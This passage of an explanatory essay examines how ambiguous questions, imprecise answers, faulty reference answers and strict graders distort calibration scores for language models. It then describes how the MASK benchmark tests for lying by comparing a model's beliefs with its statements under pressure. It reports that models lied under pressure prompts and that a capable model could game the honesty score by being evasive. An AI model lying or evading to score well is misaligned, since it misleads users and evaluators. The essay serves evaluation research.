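Suppose a model knows both dates for certain but assigns a 60% chance that the question is about the cinema release and 40% to the premiere. We ask it the question 100 times in separate conversations. It answers with the cinema date 60 times and the premiere date 40 times, and it states 100% confidence each time because it has no doubt about either date.

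If the grader accepts only the cinema date, the model is right 60% of the time and has a calibration error of 40 percentage points. If the grader accepts only the premiere date, the error is 60 points. Both grading rules mark some answers wrong even though every answer was true under the reading the model had chosen.

The model could instead state the probability that it has chosen the intended reading, which is 60% if it answers with the cinema date and 40% if it answers with the premiere date. The table compares the two policies.

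| Confidence stated | Cinema date accepted | Premiere date accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for either date | Error 40 points, Brier 0.40 | Error 60 points, Brier 0.60 | Error 0, Brier 0 |
| 60% for cinema, 40% for premiere | Error 40 points, Brier 0.16 | Error 60 points, Brier 0.36 | Error 48 points, Brier 0.24 |

The cautious policy gets a better Brier score when the grader accepts only one date, but its calibration error on this question is no smaller, because the grader's choice is fixed and an answer given with 60% confidence is always accepted or always rejected. Over many similar questions, the cautious model would be perfectly calibrated if the reference answer matched its preferred reading 60% of the time. But if the grader accepts both dates, the same model looks underconfident.

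A moderate share of such questions is enough to change a benchmark's result. If 40% of the questions were like this one, a model that stated 100% confidence every time and was right about all the others would be marked right 84% of the time. It would look almost as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol despite making no factual errors.

### Ambiguous questions in real tests

Min and colleagues asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common cause (39%) was that it was unclear which event the question referred to. For example, one question was about when two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* got married, but they had an informal wedding in season 5 and a legal one in season 7.

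The annotators often missed possible interpretations. When two people worked independently and a third checked their answers, 51–56% of questions were found to have several answers, compared with 47% when one person worked alone. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that is visible in the wording, such as "Who won?", from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. The Harry Potter question is of the second type, because readers would have to know about the premiere to suspect that the question was ambiguous.

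Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, tested which measures of confidence survive ambiguity. They treat the probability of an answer as a sum over readings:

P(answer) = sum of P(reading) × P(answer given that reading)

Google's PaLM first wrote out its reading of a question and then answered it. The researchers took ten samples and measured agreement by counting how many matched the model's main answer. On clear questions, agreement had a calibration error of 10 points, compared with 14 for likelihood. On a set that included ambiguous questions, the error was 12 points for agreement and 32 for likelihood. Repeated sampling helps because the samples vary when the model is unsure of either the question's meaning or the answer.

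The result also depended on the grader. Loose grading accepted the answer to any listed reading. Strict grading accepted only the answer to the listed reading closest to the one the model had written down. Cole and colleagues report that the choice did not change the order of the methods. That is true of how well the methods ranked right answers above wrong ones, but their own calibration figures reverse on questions with a missing date or place:

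| Missing detail | Method | Calibration error, loose grading | Calibration error, strict grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Likelihood | 22.3 points | 15.7 points |
| Date | Agreement | 11.9 points | 16.7 points |
| Place | Likelihood | 22.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Place | Agreement | 12.0 points | 17.6 points |

Strict grading lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on both sets, and the error of the likelihood method fell by almost the same amount. The likelihoods had been too low, so marking more answers wrong brought accuracy closer to them. A stricter grader can make an underconfident method look better calibrated even though its answers haven't changed. Strict grading still matches the claimed event more closely here, because the model's output specified which question it was answering.

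A model's answers can vary between samples even when the model isn't uncertain. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with essential context removed. A request to "name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two acceptable answers, so a well-informed model may alternate between them and appear uncertain. When context was missing, models often answered based on one reading of the question and appeared confident.

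Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 measures of confidence on five models, and all 16 became worse at separating good answers from bad ones when the questions had several acceptable answers or lacked context. For stated confidence, the score fell from 0.61 on clear questions to 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.42 when the researchers mixed clear questions with ones that lacked context. On questions with missing context, the grader counted only a request for clarification as correct. This is reasonable because the researchers had made those questions unanswerable, but the score therefore no longer measures only whether answers are true.

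### Correct answers that are less precise

A model may get the year of a person's birth right but the day wrong. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its sampled answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The year was correct, but none of the full dates were. Grading against the full date would mark all three answers wrong, and a check for identical answers would find no agreement, even though all three give the same year.

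Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions with answers at several levels of detail, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" for a place of birth. When Google's PaLM 2 models answered in the usual way, accepting less precise answers raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, because they nearly always gave a detailed answer even when it was wrong. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the samples had in common, so that three different dates in 1958 would become "1958". With this method, accepting less precise answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

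Confidence should rise as an answer becomes less precise, just as the chance of a storm rises as the time window widens. A model might reasonably be 5% sure of "March 22, 1958" and 95% sure of "1958". If it gives the full date but states its confidence in the year, a scorer will record extreme overconfidence.

The objection to accepting imprecise answers is that they are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that anyone could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, so they report a separate score for informativeness, which gives less credit to less precise answers. A scorer could also state the required precision in the question, as in "In what year was Mark Bils born?"

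### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes it as a simple and reliable test. Haas and colleagues at Google later reduced the set to 1,000 questions. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer and 44 whose sources gave numbers more than 5% apart, which together were 12% of the questions checked.

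The original set probably had a smaller share of faulty questions. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This keeps the test hard, but it also favours questions with a wrong reference answer, because good models will all fail those.

Their next step isolated the effect of grading. They kept the same 1,073 questions but added an acceptable range to numerical answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. One question asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer was 2,111,578, and the old grader rejected an answer that was 46 visitors too low. The new rule accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. This is a sensible test of whether a model roughly knows the figure, but the question asks for an exact number. A model that took the wording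 literally could rightly state low confidence, then look underconfident because the new rule accepted its answer.

Some ambiguity is easy to remove beforehand. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only facts that don't change, such as the capital of France, and facts tied to a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995.

### Graders who disagree

Tests with open-ended answers need a grader, which may be a program that looks for the reference text, another language model, or a person. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that the choice of grader can reverse a conclusion about calibration.

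In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two models answered 300 trivia questions and stated their confidence. The researchers marked some of the answers by exact text matching, then fitted and selected rules for adjusting the stated confidence. They tested the selected rules on 141 other answers that people had also marked. People judged 115 of these correct (82%). Exact matching accepted only 67 of the 141 (48%), and none that people had judged wrong. Under exact matching, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have looked overconfident by 34 percentage points.

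The adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 better than the original under exact matching, but 0.103 worse under the human labels. This happens because wrongly rejecting a correct answer gives the better score to whichever confidence was lower. For example, the model was 100% sure of one correct answer, and the adjustment lowered this to 72%. If the grader accepts the answer, the penalty is 0 for the original confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted one. If the grader wrongly rejects it, the penalties are 1 and 0.52.

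This matters when a system withholds answers below a certain confidence. With a cutoff of 80%, the selected rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study on 255 new questions, the original confidence again scored better against the human labels, but by only 0.017, which could be chance. The pilot shows that such a reversal can happen, but is a poor basis for estimating its usual size.

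Language models grade answers better than text matching does, but they still reject many good answers. In a larger test, three model graders that saw only the reference answers lowered the scores of correct answers by an average of 16–20%. Feng and colleagues' own grader, which also looks up evidence when the references don't settle the matter, lowered them by only 8%. Strict grading probably doesn't explain the pattern reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, since the Anthropic model looked close to calibrated in the same audit. But a grader as strict as the first three would produce the same pattern, marking about 82% of answers as right if 98% were true.

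Two human annotators who fact-checked 400 answers disagreed on 44, and a third decided those cases. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) compared a model grader with three people and found generally good agreement, with minor inconsistencies in ambiguous cases.

A scorer can correct for a grader's average error by checking a sample by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction whose margin of error accounts for the sample size. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the same correction for every model. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%, but the grader wrongly rejects 20% of A's correct answers and 10% of B's. Their recorded scores are 64% and 67.5%. If we correct both for an average rejection rate of 15%, we get 75% and 79%, so the worse model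 still scores higher.

### When to ask and when to assume

A model can ask what the user means by a question instead of guessing. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) paired 5,653 ambiguous questions with clarifying questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues examine whole conversations in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026).

Dutta and colleagues took 1,142 of the ambiguous questions collected by Min and colleagues and made a separate test case for each reading, 3,649 in total. In each case, a simulated user has one reading in mind. If the model answers under another reading, the user corrects it. If the model asks a question, the user answers it if it is relevant and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgment. The conversation can last up to ten turns.

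Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered immediately. The table shows how three kinds of instruction affected GPT-5.4. The first two columns of numbers are averages per conversation. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
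| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Advice based on earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask questions prevented most wrong assumptions, but it made conversations long, and the model kept returning to points the user had already settled. Its final accuracy also fell from 63% to 60%. The best instructions told it when a question was worth asking. Telling it to ask questions worked better for drawing charts from data, where it raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%.

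The design makes assuming one reading of a question look worse than it would in ordinary use, because it counts every reading equally. Each question has an average of 3.2 readings. A model that always answers immediately with the same reading can match only one of them, so at most 31% of its conversations can be clean. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32% and 31%. If nine out of ten people who ask about the Harry Potter film want the cinema date, a model that assumes this reading will be right 90% of the time.

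Whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the model has a 40% chance of having the wrong reading, asking is worthwhile when a wrong reading would be more than 2.5 times as bad as an extra question. For the film, the best reply is to give both dates in one sentence. Dutta and colleagues did not test such a reply and would treat each date as a separate assumption.

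In some of the study's failures, the criterion was clear but the model answered a different question. Models sometimes ignored a phrase such as "as of 2017", or named a team when the user wanted a league.

### How MASK tests for lies

Calibration doesn't show whether a model says what it believes, because a false statement may be an honest mistake or may contradict the model's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true.

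Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. Ren and colleagues use a practical definition, under which a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. Their test has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and works as follows:

1. Each example has a proposition with one part left open, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". The correct value is 11.4%.
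2. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement.
3. In separate conversations, a neutral prompt asks for the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
4. Another language model reads each reply and fills in the open part of the proposition. A vague reply such as "some people say" leaves it blank.
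5. A program compares the values. If the statement differs from the belief, it records a lie. A separate comparison of the belief with the correct value measures accuracy.

Comparing what a model believes with what it says under pressure separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model that believes the poverty rate was 15% and says so is inaccurate but honest, while one that believes it was 11.4% and says 5% is lying.

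The comparison works only if the belief and the statement are about the same proposition. Suppose there is also a second poverty rate that counts government benefits as income, and it was 9%. A mismatch between the two measures can then cause either kind of error:

| Neutral question and answer | Statement under pressure | Result of the comparison | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rate: 11.4% | Rate after benefits: 9% | Lie | Both answers were true |
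| Rate after benefits: 9% | Official rate: 9% | Honest | The model knew the official rate was 11.4% and lied |

Ren and colleagues prevent much of this by fixing one proposition for each example and mapping both replies onto it. They first considered having a grader compare the replies directly but found this unreliable. They left out matters of opinion and tried to use years covered by the models' training data. They also avoided prompts that mention "new evidence", because the evidence could change a model's belief, and its new statement would then be sincere. The lead authors reviewed nearly every example by hand.

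These safeguards don't remove the problem. Asking the same question three times detects an unstable belief, but if the question refers to the wrong poverty rate, repeating it won't reveal the error. The indirect questions are more likely to reveal such a mismatch, but only yes-or-no propositions have them. The propositions and neutral questions were themselves written by a language model from the pressure prompts, and it could have misunderstood what a prompt was about.

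Ren and colleagues checked 150 results by labelling the replies themselves, and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of cases. This agreement measures how well the grader maps replies onto a proposition, but it might not reveal a proposition that fitted one of the prompts badly. In a more independent check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as honest or as lies.

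### A change of meaning or a change of answer

When a model's statement differs from its belief, a scorer can find out why by making the question more precise. Suppose a model gives a poverty rate of 11.4% under a neutral prompt and 9% under a pressure prompt. The scorer can name the official poverty measure and repeat both prompts. If the model now gives 11.4% both times, the original answers differed because it interpreted "poverty rate" in two ways. If it still gives 9% under pressure, it has changed its answer to the same question, which is much stronger evidence of lying.

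A change of meaning can also mislead. A model writing for a politician might quote the 9% rate without naming the measure, so that readers compare it with last year's official rate. The number is true, so a test for false statements will not catch this. MASK deliberately does not test for deception by omission, which is harder to grade consistently.

The main argument against always giving a model the benefit of the doubt is that if graders accept any reading that makes a statement true, the model can learn to leave its statements open to several readings. Similarly, a model taking a factual test can list several guesses, one of which is likely to be right. Haas and colleagues count such a list as no attempt unless the model commits to one answer.

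MASK's main honesty score, which is 100% minus the rate of lying, can reward vagueness. It gives full credit for evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no consistent belief. The results for three models, all from early 2025 or before, show the effect:

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Neither | Honesty score | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
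| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 56.5% | 62% |

The tiny Llama model has the best honesty score of the 32 models in the full table, although it was explicitly honest in only 14% of cases. Its knowledge is so limited that it often has no consistent belief to contradict, so it probably isn't concealing beliefs. But a capable model could get the same score by being evasive, and the honesty score alone would not distinguish the two cases.

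Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power are more accurate but not more honest. The correlation between computing power and the honesty score was −0.60, but it weakened when they left out cases in which the model had no consistent belief. Part of the apparent decline in honesty therefore came from small models that often had no consistent belief to contradict.

Counting every evasion as a lie would be unfair, because a model may have a good reason not to answer. The scorer should accept an unclear statement at first, then ask the model to clarify it. For example, a model should not count as having lied if it explains that it was using the poverty rate after benefits and gives the official rate when asked. If it still does not specify which rate it used, the scorer can record an evasion and publish the evasion rate beside the rate of lying.
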